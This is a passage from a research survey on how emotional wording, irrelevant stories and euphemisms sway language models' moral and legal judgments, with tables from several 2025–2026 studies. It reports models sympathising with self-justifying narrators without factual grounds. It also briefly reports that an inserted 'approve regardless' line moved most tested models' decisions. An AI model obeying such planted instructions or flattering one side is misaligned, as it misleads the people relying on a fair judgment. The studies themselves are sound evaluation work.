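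*What Did They Mean?*, an exploratory study by Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), tested the March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash on ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. The models developed the narrator's own interpretation in 13 of 36 replies to first-person prompts and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones. Third-person prompts may have made the models less inclined to take sides, but the difference could easily be chance, and a single researcher coded the replies. More relevant to the remedy, third-person prompts barely changed how often the models gave advice that presupposed one interpretation, which happened in 32 of the 36 first-person replies and 31 of the 36 third-person ones.

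A neutral rewriter has to decide which words carry only attitude, and will sometimes remove a fact along with the tone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print an example about a gaming chair that the narrator's boyfriend had handed over. In the original excerpt, he says after the break-up that the narrator can keep it. The third-person excerpt still has him saying so, but doesn't mention the break-up. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva may have shortened the excerpts for printing. If the full retelling also left out that detail, it lost important evidence, because a promise made after the relationship ended is better evidence of a lasting gift than one made during it. At least three of the four models changed their verdict on that post.

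It is safer to judge a neutral retelling alongside the original account than in place of it. After someone has checked that the retelling keeps every fact relevant to the verdict, the adjudicator can judge both versions using the same question and labels. If the two verdicts agree, the teller's style probably didn't decide the matter. If they differ by more than verdicts on the same text vary when it is resubmitted, the case is close enough to deserve a human reader or further questions. Facts the teller left out will be missing from both versions. A neutral retelling of the company's short account of the 212 deleted files would still omit the owner's request to keep them, and it would look more impartial than the original.

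## Emotional language added to everyday moral situations

One of the easiest ways to slant an account is to say how the narrator felt, because this requires no false statement about what happened. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect on 4,678 situations, each described in only a sentence or so. They chose situations on which people tend to disagree from the Social-Chem-101 dataset, which had drawn them from r/AmItheAsshole.

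For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one negative emotion (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then inserted each emotion using whichever of four templates sounded most natural: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]", or an adverb such as "angrily". For example, "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" in the positive version, with "sadness" replacing "relief" in the negative one.

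Seven models rated every version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The last column below gives the positive shift minus the negative shift. This is the fairest comparison because the two emotional versions are similar in form, while the original is often a bare phrase without an "I".

| Model | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
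| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

One word shifted Qwen-3-8B's ratings by more than a third of the scale's range but barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's average rating. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the smaller model's ratings changed more.

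The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful because of how Saim and Jiang asked for the ratings. They showed the model all three versions together, told it to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added", and asked it to compare each emotional version with the original. This encourages the model to react to a word it might otherwise have ignored, though seeing the versions side by side could also weaken the reaction by making it obvious that the act is the same. An adjudicator that receives a party's account sees only one version and isn't told to consider the effect of emotional wording.

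### What relief implies

Among the positive emotions, compassion raised acceptability the most. On a separate set of situations where people largely agree, it added 1.91 points for Qwen-3-8B and 1.79 for Llama-3.1-8B. Relief, pride and joy sometimes lowered acceptability, and on that same set relief lowered it by 0.44 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Remorse, a negative emotion, raised acceptability. When Saim and Jiang left relief and remorse out of the main averages, the other emotions fitted the expected pattern better, and Qwen-3-30B's average change for negative emotions went from an unexpected +0.15 to −0.38.

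A model that reacted only to whether a word is pleasant would treat relief much like joy. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator expected bad consequences, and so knew the act was questionable, whereas remorse acknowledges a wrong. They left explanations such as "because..." out of the templates so that the emotion words would convey only feeling, but a reader will naturally wonder what caused an unexplained emotion.

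In the example about the daughter, the parent might be relieved because she had been talking to a dangerous stranger and now can't, which would make the ban easier to justify. The parent might equally be relieved to have stopped arguing about screen time, which would make the ban look selfish. "Sadness" suggests a parent who didn't want to do this and perhaps had a serious reason. The parent's reason matters to the verdict, but both words are only weak evidence of it, and relief could point either way. They therefore justify a small change in the rating but not a large one.

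"Out of compassion" also states a motive. Telling a sister's husband about her debts out of compassion is different conduct from telling him out of anger, both in most people's moral view and under some legal rules. Comparing the templates would help, because if ratings moved after "Out of anger" but not after "Feeling anger", the models would be responding to the motive rather than the mood.

Whether an emotion counts as evidence also depends on the rule. In the deleted files case, the company's relief at the deletion would not be evidence of whether the owner had asked to keep the files, so a model that became more lenient because of that relief would be responding only to tone.

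The ranking of emotions also needs some caution. GPT-5.1 chose emotions that suited each situation and would create a strong moral contrast, so compassion was probably added to situations where somebody needed help. Saim and Jiang say they used every emotion equally often, but different emotions could still have been paired with different kinds of conduct.

### Human raters and reversed orderings

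Four people rated 100 of the situations in all three versions. Their average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion added and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, and call the difference an alignment gap.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement among the four people, though. Their gaps, measured as in the table, were +0.57, +0.16, −0.13 and −0.77. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3-30B fall inside that range, while Qwen-3-8B is far outside it. So the claim that models overreact is convincing for the small models but weak for the two strongest. All four people also gave higher ratings when the narrator felt remorse, as most of the models did, which supports the idea that readers learn something from remorse.

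To find out whether an emotion could overturn a clear moral distinction, Saim and Jiang turned to 1,008 claims from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions. The claims come in groups of four that differ by a few words, two of them reasonable and two not. Expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner "because it's our anniversary" would be a claim of the reasonable kind, and expecting it "because I cheated on him" of the unreasonable kind. Every claim in a group received the same pair of emotions. Let $G$ be the average rating of the reasonable claims minus that of the unreasonable ones:

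$$G = \bar{s}_{\text{reasonable}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unreasonable}}.$$

If the average is 5.5 for the reasonable claims and 3.0 for the unreasonable ones, $G$ is 2.5. If adding anger changes the averages to 4.0 and 4.5, $G$ becomes −0.5, meaning the model rates the unreasonable claims as more acceptable. Saim and Jiang call this a flip. Flips happened in 18% of groups with positive emotions and 19% with negative ones for Qwen-3-8B, in 11% and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B, and in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

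The paper's abstract describes the highest figure as a reversal of up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the models gave only ratings. Each flip concerns the averages of a whole group, unlike the verdict flips counted in the Reddit study. Under the published definition, flips also include corrections of a wrong ordering and changes from a clear ordering to a tie. There is no noise floor for comparison, so a rate of 3 or 4% could be mostly chance. The paper also reports that an emotion narrowed the difference between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18 to 58% of groups. This is hard to interpret, because a difference that varied at random would narrow about half of the time.

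### Unpleasant stories unrelated to the case

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, largely avoided the problem of implied evidence by using emotional material unrelated to the moral question. They took 30 short narratives from a psychological database, ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from ordinary duties. In a pleasant story, "you" have a slow Saturday breakfast with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk, foul-smelling man grabs your sleeve outside a train station. Each prompt gives the story, then the word "Later", then the moral question.

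In one task, the model had to choose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers and calculated

$$\text{MMAP} = \frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f) + p(a_v)},$$

where $a_f$ is the action that follows a common moral rule and $a_v$ is the one that breaks it. MMAP stands for marginal moral action probability. The table gives its average, in per cent, for low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one action is clearly better. The last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

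| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Unpleasant minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 | −12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | −0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B. Its average fell by 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value, when an unpleasant story was added. But a neutral story alone lowered it by 20.5 points, so most of the fall shows that almost any irrelevant text can disrupt a very small model. Only about 9 points can be attributed to the story being unpleasant. Qwen3 4B is better evidence of an emotional effect, because its average did not fall with neutral stories but fell by almost 13 points with unpleasant ones.

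For Qwen3 4B, the difference between neutral and unpleasant stories was 5.5 points in ambiguous scenarios, less than half the difference in unambiguous ones. The Reddit verdicts, by contrast, flipped most where a model was already unsure. However, both actions in the ambiguous scenarios break some moral rule, so the measure used here is less informative about them.

Shaw and colleagues also had the models judge 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. After reading an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B gave the verdict "everyone at fault" a probability of 7.1%, up from 0, and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 6.2%, up from 1.7%. The increases for Qwen3 4B (3.3 to 6.3%) and GPT-4.1 (2.7 to 3.9%) could be due to chance. Shaw and colleagues interpret the pattern as growing disapproval of other people's behaviour.

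Qwen3 4B's other verdicts don't fit that description, since it blamed the narrator far less after an unpleasant story. Its share of "narrator at fault" verdicts fell from 48.5% with no story to 22.1% after a neutral story and 12.4% after an unpleasant one, while "other party at fault" rose from 46.6% to 78.9%. Again, most of the change was already present after the neutral story. None of GPT-4.1's verdict shares moved by more than 3 points.

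The relative length of the story and the situation being judged may partly explain this. In a third task, the models read stories averaging 941 characters, then judged everyday actions described in about 57 characters. Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "wrong" rose from 17% after a neutral story to 33% after an unpleasant one, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly, from 35% to 33%.

### Whose emotion is it?

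Saim and Jiang's sentences attribute the emotion to the person being judged, as one-sided accounts usually do, while the distractor study attributes it to "you". For the Reddit posts and the short everyday actions, "you" is the judge, because the story is in the system prompt just before the instructions for judging. A party to a dispute can't normally write in the system prompt, and has no obvious reason to describe a stranger at a train station.

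The distractor study therefore shows that emotional text can shift some models' answers even when it has almost no bearing on the case, and its neutral stories separate the effect of emotion from that of extra text. But it doesn't measure how much a party would gain by writing emotionally about the dispute itself. The emotion-insertion study is closer to a test of loaded wording because it attaches the emotion to the act, but it can't establish that the resulting shift is a mistake. Saim and Jiang also didn't include a neutral insertion, such as "Feeling awake, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet".

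The irrelevant stories could be relevant, depending on how a model interpreted the question. The two-action scenarios used the question "Which of the following would you do?" In one case, where the story involved an untidy roommate, Qwen3 4B with reasoning switched on wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered what such a person would be likely to do. That is a sensible way to predict behaviour but a mistaken way to judge what is right, and the wording of the question allows either reading.

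A cleaner test would combine the strengths of both designs by beginning the full account of the 212 files with "We were heartbroken by what followed" in one version and "We keep a record of what followed" in the other. Any flips beyond the noise floor would then be an unwarranted response to emotion.

### Telling the model to ignore it

Shaw and colleagues repeated the low-ambiguity test with an added instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context, which clearly helped one of the four models. For Qwen3 4B, the difference between neutral and unpleasant stories shrank from 12.7 points to 2.8. It went from 9.2 to 8.0 for Llama 3.2 3B and grew from 2.1 to 3.1 for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-4.1, the difference was almost zero even without the instruction. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering helped at least as much, cutting the difference from 11.3 points to 1.2, although that comparison used only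 50 scenarios.

A firm rule may matter more than an instruction to ignore emotion. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, nine decisions with explicit criteria. In one, a mortgage refinance applicant has a credit score of 672, below the minimum of 680. One version added a vivid story of housing insecurity and danger, and another added a passage of similar length about a botanical garden. With an instruction to ignore the story, the rate of favourable decisions differed by 0.1 percentage points between the emotional and neutral versions (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4).

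Removing the instruction hardly changed the difference, which was then +1.0 points (−2.5 to +4.6). In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins also deleted the rule that made hardship stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts of the case, and the difference was +2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8). When a decisive fact changed, for example a credit score rising from 672 to 700, the models gave the correct new decision 82% of the time, so they weren't simply repeating one answer.

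These results don't contradict the studies of everyday conduct, where no threshold determines the answer. Chun and Elkins also tried three vaguer cases. In one, which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the emotional story raised favourable decisions by 8.2 points. The interval runs from −1.5 to +17.9, so this may be chance, but one would expect emotion to influence decisions when the standard is vague. A cruder tactic, inserting a line that told the models to approve regardless, moved decisions by 51 points, and seven of the eight models complied.

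A blanket instruction to disregard emotion also loses information when the emotion is evidence. A model that obeyed it would ignore the parent's relief and not consider whether the daughter had been in danger. Neither study tried having the model state what fact, if any, an emotional word implies and treat that fact as uncertain until someone confirms it, but this might work better.

### Evidence from newer models

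Nobody appears to have repeated the insertion or distractor experiments on models released in 2026. The newest models tested in either, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were released in late 2025 and reacted least to an inserted emotion.

The closest test on current models concerns the quality of answers, not moral conduct. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a question, then rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They compared the resulting changes in the models' choices with those caused by resubmitting the same prompt. The judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. Emotional tone affected the typed decision models more than any other irrelevant cue tested. When the better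 answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model picked it 42% of the time, down from 99%. The 2026 language models were less biased overall than the typed decision models.

Part of the fall to 42% may be reasonable. Both answers in this test were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. The judges also had to consider helpfulness, and a furious or terrified explanation of a maths problem is arguably less helpful than a calm one. That reason doesn't apply to a dispute about deleted files, where the adjudicator isn't judging the quality of the prose.

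Emotion also does not always help the person who expresses it. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested whether six commercial models would encourage users in hasty decisions. Only Claude Opus treated a user's distress as a reason for more caution. Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that an emotional plea can count against a defendant in simulated trials. A tester who looks only for verdicts that move in the teller's favour would miss both effects.

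## Euphemism and understated reports

A euphemism can lead readers to picture a milder act than the one that took place. Psychologists have measured this effect in people, which gives a starting point for studying it in models.

### Milder names for bribery and fraud

In the experiments reported in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a total of 3,081 participants judged other people's wrongdoing, such as bribery and fraud, described with either a euphemism or a direct term. Those who read the euphemism thought the wrongdoing less severe and were less inclined to punish it.

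Stanley and colleagues attribute the second effect to the first. The label changes how readers understand the act, and an act that seems milder seems to deserve less punishment. If that is right, an adjudicator could apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because it would already have taken the act to be milder than it was.

When Stanley and colleagues prompted participants to translate the euphemism back into direct language, its effects on their judgments of severity and punishment shrank but didn't disappear. People who knew what the mild phrase stood for still didn't adjust their judgments enough.

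In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) replaced disagreeable terms with related agreeable ones, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation". The journal version drew on 1,906 US residents. They judged an action more favourably when it was described with the agreeable term. They also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and trusted speakers who used them more than they trusted liars. A party who writes "enhanced interrogation" therefore risks much less than one who denies that anything happened. In the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak*, Walker adds that such language may often go "without correction". This is especially likely when the other party has no chance to object.

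The agreeable terms had less influence when the description gave more detail about the action, though they still had some. This suggests that they work partly by leaving out information and partly through tone. "Enhanced interrogation" doesn't specify what the interrogators did, so a reader may assume something mild. The company that wrote only that its agent "freed space in the folder" left a similar gap. The influence that remains in a detailed description is closer to a pure effect of tone, provided that the details omit nothing important.

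The direct alternative to a euphemism is often not neutral either. "Torture", "bribery" and "fraud" name offences, so using one comes close to stating the verdict. If a company calls a payment to an official a "consulting fee" and its opponent calls it a "bribe", a sound adjudicator should ask who paid whom, how much, and for what, rather than adopt either label. A tester who wants a neutral baseline should describe the conduct ("the interrogators kept the prisoner awake for three days") and compare both labels with that description. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a difference between the two versions comes from the mild word making the verdict more lenient, the harsh word making it more severe, or both.

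Language models learn from human writing, so they may have absorbed the same associations, but the human results can't establish that. The model experiments below study euphemism indirectly, by looking at how a speaker reports events, single words that change the act, and the components inside a model that produce a judgment.

### Patients who play down their symptoms

Samanta and colleagues built two conversational tests around the distinction their equation makes between the facts of a case and the style in which they are told. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in two families that date from 2024. Three are Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and four are Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion.

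In the medical test, the model advises a patient on how soon to seek care. The 100 cases are divided evenly among four levels: emergency, urgent (care today), observation (wait a day or two) and routine. Each case has five to eight pieces of information, and a simulated patient reveals one per message in an assigned style. The accurate patient reports symptoms in neutral language, the minimiser plays them down, the hypochondriac dwells on the worst possibility, and a fourth patient insists on a diagnosis found online.

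The minimiser comes closest to a party using euphemisms. In a chest-pain case from Samanta and colleagues, the accurate patient reports a dull ache in the middle of the chest, while the minimiser reports "a little chest discomfort" and suspects a pulled muscle. Both say that the pain sometimes reaches the shoulder and gets worse on the stairs. The accurate patient also says that it eases a little with rest, which the minimiser leaves out of the corresponding messages. Pain that comes with exertion and eases with rest can be a sign of heart disease, so the understated version omits a useful fact as well as sounding less worried. If the minimiser never mentions it later, the two accounts don't contain the same facts.

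The larger models became fairly good at recognising the patient's style. By the middle of the conversation, the best of them gave the true style a probability of about 80%, compared with 25% for guessing. The smallest stayed much closer to 25%. But recognising the style did not reliably improve the advice. Samanta and colleagues therefore asked a further question, in which they named the style the model had inferred and told it to consider the underlying symptoms instead of the framing. This reduced the urgency error for several of the medium-sized and large models.

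An adjudicator could use this procedure by first describing how a party tells the story and then ruling on the events themselves. However, a model that mistakes a plain speaker for someone who is playing things down will correct for an understatement that isn't there. A patient might then go to hospital unnecessarily, and in a dispute the model would find a party guilty of something worse than the party had described.

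The size of the urgency errors is a poor measure of the effect of understatement. Even when patients reported accurately, the models got between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases wrong, often by calling them emergencies. With "observation" cases, the smaller models tended to advise too much urgency and the larger ones too little. Understatement could even improve a model's score, because a patient's remark that it is probably nothing might lead a model that wrongly treats an urgent case as an emergency to choose the correct level.

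### Narrators who concede and narrators who defend

The second test uses 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. The top-voted verdict blamed the narrator in 14 posts and cleared the narrator in the other 86. A second copy of the tested model plays the narrator and reveals the facts one message at a time. It tells the story neutrally, with guilt ("conceding"), or with indignation ("defending"). The tested model replies as an adviser. After each new fact, Samanta and colleagues ask it separately whether the narrator was in the wrong and measure the probability it gives each answer. They ask twice, swapping the order of the two answers, to cancel any preference for the one listed first or second.

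They conclude that style did not significantly change the final verdict when the two groups of posts counted equally. That conclusion rests on an average error, which can be written as

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - p_{\text{blamed}}) + p_{\text{cleared}}\right],$$

where $p_{\text{blamed}}$ is the model's average probability of fault on the 14 posts where the community blamed the narrator, and $p_{\text{cleared}}$ is the same average on the other 86. Suppose a defensive tone raises both by 10 points. Every narrator then gets more blame, but the error stays exactly the same, because the model has become more accurate on one group and less accurate on the other. Something like this happened with the smallest Qwen model. The errors in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

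| Model | Style | Probability of fault, blamed posts | Probability of fault, cleared posts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Neutral | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| | Conceding | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| | Defending | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | Neutral | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| | Conceding | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| | Defending | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Qwen 3B blamed defending narrators more than conceding ones, by 9 points in the first group and 13 in the second, but its error barely changed. The published conclusion is about accuracy, so it is compatible with modest shifts in the verdicts, which reached about 15 points at most.

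Most of these models were also poor judges even with neutral narrators. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.5, and six of the seven models had errors between about 0.45 and 0.56. They hardly distinguished the narrators whom the community blamed from those it cleared. Llama 70B was the only clear exception. The small effect of style on the other models' verdicts isn't reassuring, because the facts had little effect on them either.

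Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data left open whether models blame narrators more for defending themselves or less for admitting doubt. As a group, the seven models tested here showed neither tendency. On the 86 cleared posts, three models blamed defending narrators more than conceding ones and four blamed them less, mostly by small amounts. On the 14 blamed posts, six of the seven models blamed conceding narrators slightly or considerably more than neutral ones, but this pattern is tentative because there were so few posts.

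Some of the extra blame may be warranted, because a concession can contain evidence. In one case, a brewery employee takes damaged cans home although the boss has forbidden it. The conceding version adds "I know it's not right", which makes it harder to argue that the employee misunderstood the ban. By the end of the conversation, Llama 70B rated it certain that the employee was in the wrong, while Llama 8B put the probability at 6% after reading the same case and admissions.

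Style had a clearer effect on the models' replies to the narrators. Claude Opus 4.7 classified the replies on the 14 blamed posts. When narrators conceded, 6 to 20% of a model's replies argued against blame that the narrator had rightly accepted, compared with at most 5% under the other styles. One narrator apologised for texting someone in the middle of the night, and Llama 3B insisted that the narrator had done nothing wrong. The probability it gave that the narrator was at fault fell from 46% to 25% over that conversation. When narrators defended themselves, Llama models sympathised with them over the other party in 26 to 48% of replies, compared with 9 to 22% when narrators conceded.

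The classifier labeled 72% of this support for defending narrators as unjustified by the facts revealed so far, compared with 60% for neutral narrators and 56% for conceding ones. These are one model's ratings of another's replies, and the replies almost never contained an explicit verdict. But they show how replies could mislead a reader even if the underlying verdict held steady, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel sees the sympathetic reply and not the probability.

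Samanta and colleagues also delivered the same facts as a bare sequence, with only "Noted" between them. The models blamed the narrator more in this format than in conversation, which suggests that talking to the narrator made them more partial. But the instructions also differed, which could account for some of the difference in blame. In the bare format, the model was told that it was judging somebody and had to answer with a letter, whereas in conversation it was told to ask questions and reflect back what it heard. Isley and colleagues found that three models from 2026 were no milder towards a first-person narrator, which is another reason not to assume that the partiality persists.

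### One word that changes the act

A model can be unaffected by euphemism simply because it is insensitive to wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to detect this. The study changed the act described but kept most of the words, which is the reverse of what a euphemism does.

One study took 30 short scenarios from earlier research on moral judgment and altered each one slightly, sometimes by a single letter. Of 374 people, some rated the original scenarios and others the altered ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated the scenarios on the same scale, ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

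| Scenario, original → altered | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → its key | +3.36 → −0.47 | +3.64 → +3.74 |
| Executed → laid off a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 → +0.04 | −4.00 → −3.61 |
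| Copied a classmate's answer sheet on → notes about the final exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the average rating changed by 2.20 points for people, but by only 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. It changed by 1.18 for Llama 3.1 and 1.25 for CENTAUR, so CENTAUR's extra training on human responses made almost no difference. Every model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but the highest correlation on the altered scenarios was 0.64. Someone who tested only the original scenarios would have concluded that these models judge conduct almost exactly as people do.

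Schröder and colleagues argue that the models generalise from similar text instead of similar meaning. That fits the prisoner and briefcase scenarios well, but it doesn't explain every result. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved slightly more than the human one when the answer sheet became notes, so it did respond to some small changes. Several altered scenarios are also odd, such as one in which somebody closes the elevator door on an "elderly mosquito". The instructions said that odd wording was not a mistake, but a model might still have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame". A reader could also take "laid off" as a euphemism for "executed", which would make −3.61 a reasonable rating.

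These models are also old. Chun and Elkins tested newer models, which usually responded correctly when a decisive fact changed, but those models had an explicit rule directing them to that fact, and Schröder and colleagues' scenarios had no such rule.

The experiment suggests an addition to any test of euphemism. Consider three sentences about the agent and the shared folder:

- The agent deleted 212 files.
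- The agent freed space by letting 212 files go for good.
- The agent freed space by letting 212 files go to the archive.

The company's rule covers only deletion. If the owner had asked the agent to keep the files, a sound adjudicator would find a breach in the first two versions but not in the third, although the third differs from the second by only a few words. A model that finds a breach in all three passes the usual test of euphemism, which requires the same verdict on the first two versions, but only because it ignores what happened to the files. Testers should therefore give credit for a stable verdict on the first two only when the model also changes its verdict on the third.

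### Cue words and moral content inside the model

Models can also have the opposite weakness and depend too much on particular words. A model that condemns conduct because it has read the word "torture" may not condemn the same conduct when it is called "enhanced interrogation", even if the rest of the account makes clear what happened. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for a related kind of dependence inside 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

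Earlier work had found internal components that change a model's answer when it completes a sentence such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Such a component might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including whether something is rude or unwise), or just to the word "morally". Prompts that have all three properties can't show which.

Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked 242 pairs, and 227 passed. The difference was moral in 80 of those pairs and concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence in 107. The other 40 didn't involve anyone's conduct. The models received every pair in two versions, one ending in "is morally" and the other in just "is".

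The main components under study were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the place where the model forms its answer. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the run on the better phrase. If the answer then became more favourable, the head had carried some of the difference. Almost all heads had larger effects on moral prompts than on the descriptive prompts used in an initial search, so a comparison of raw effects would have made nearly everything look moral. They used each head's share instead,

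$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|},$$

where $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$ and the sum runs over all the model's heads. If one head moves the answer by 0.02 and the absolute effects of all heads add up to 0.10, its share is 20%.

The new pairs were also used to test the ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in the initial search. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads had the same share on moral pairs as on pairs about the other norms (a ratio of 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads apparently help to judge whether anything is good or bad, including both cruel remarks and careless shortcuts. Removing their output reduced the models' preference for the better moral phrase by about a fifth, whether or not the prompt contained "morally".

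Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns that a second program extracts from a model's internal state. Features that had seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the cue word "morally". A phrase about a harvest after steady rain, followed by "is morally", activated them almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. Without the cue word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level.

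These findings do not establish that euphemism fools these models, because the word "morally" is part of the question, whereas a euphemism changes the description of the act. The finding about features does suggest that researchers may mislabel a component as "moral" if they test it only on prompts that contain the word. The heads, which affect the answer much more than the features do, kept working when the word was absent.

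The study's implications for words in the description are less certain. The heads attend to the words that differ between the two phrases, such as "comforting" and "mocking", but each of those words both names an act and conveys an attitude to it. Another set of features, which separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms, included some for words such as "stealing" and "torture". Removing that set reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 5 to 10% in four of the ten cases tested without "morally". If the loaded words were responsible for that reduction, replacing "torture" with a mild phrase should make a model slightly more lenient, enough to change a borderline verdict but rarely a clear one. This inference is loose because the set also contained many features for function words and punctuation.

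Two further results suggest that the models' judgments do not simply depend on loaded words. In two Llama models, a group of neurons that contributes to moral judgments still had its effect on 73 additional pairs of phrases that differed only in a number or a morally neutral word, such as "with" or "without". Liga and colleagues also made 23 comparisons between harm to others and harm to oneself, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Models distinguished the good and bad versions more sharply when other people bore the harm in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less sharply in none. The phrase "your child's" is not condemnatory, so the models must have used some information about who was at risk.

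Liga and colleagues mostly read the models' judgments from words such as "wrong" and "acceptable". When the models instead chose between two labelled options, in only about half of the models did removing the ten heads do more damage than removing any of the random sets of heads. A model that adjudicates by picking from a list of verdicts may therefore rely partly on other components.

Euphemism can help distinguish a model that depends on loaded words from one that follows only the general topic. If the company replaces "deleted" with "letting 212 files go for good", the first model should become more lenient and the second should not change. Copying head outputs between the two versions would directly test whether the model depends on the wording. If the copied output made the answer more lenient even though the rest of the account stated that nobody could recover the files, the mild phrase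 itself would be responsible.

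## Defendants' pleas and lawyers' arguments before model jurors and judges

Courts expect one-sided accounts. Defendants hope to be acquitted, lawyers argue for their clients, and whoever decides the case should take all of it seriously. A model may therefore be right to change its verdict after reading such an account, so the experiments have to distinguish the effect of relevant points from that of emotional appeals or fluency.

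### Five hundred trials with and without a plea

Wu's finding that an emotional plea can count against a defendant comes from JuryBench, a set of simulated trials. GPT-5.4 wrote its 500 criminal cases, which span about 400 charges under US law, and a practising lawyer checked them. Every case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. Each has a statement of about 15 sentences that asks for sympathy, justifies the conduct, expresses remorse, or mixes these.

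Twenty models each played 12 jurors, whose politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The jurors voted without deliberating, and chose either "not guilty" or a charge from a list. They judged every case with the statement and without it. A legal expert scored each verdict from 0 for an acquittal to 15 for the gravest crimes, so the effect of a statement on one juror's vote is

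$$SE = s_{\text{without}} - s_{\text{with}},$$

and a positive number means that the statement made the verdict milder. The table gives six of the models, and an average calculated from the published rates for all 20.

| Model | Milder | Harsher | Same severity | Average $SE$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | +0.55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% | +0.31 |
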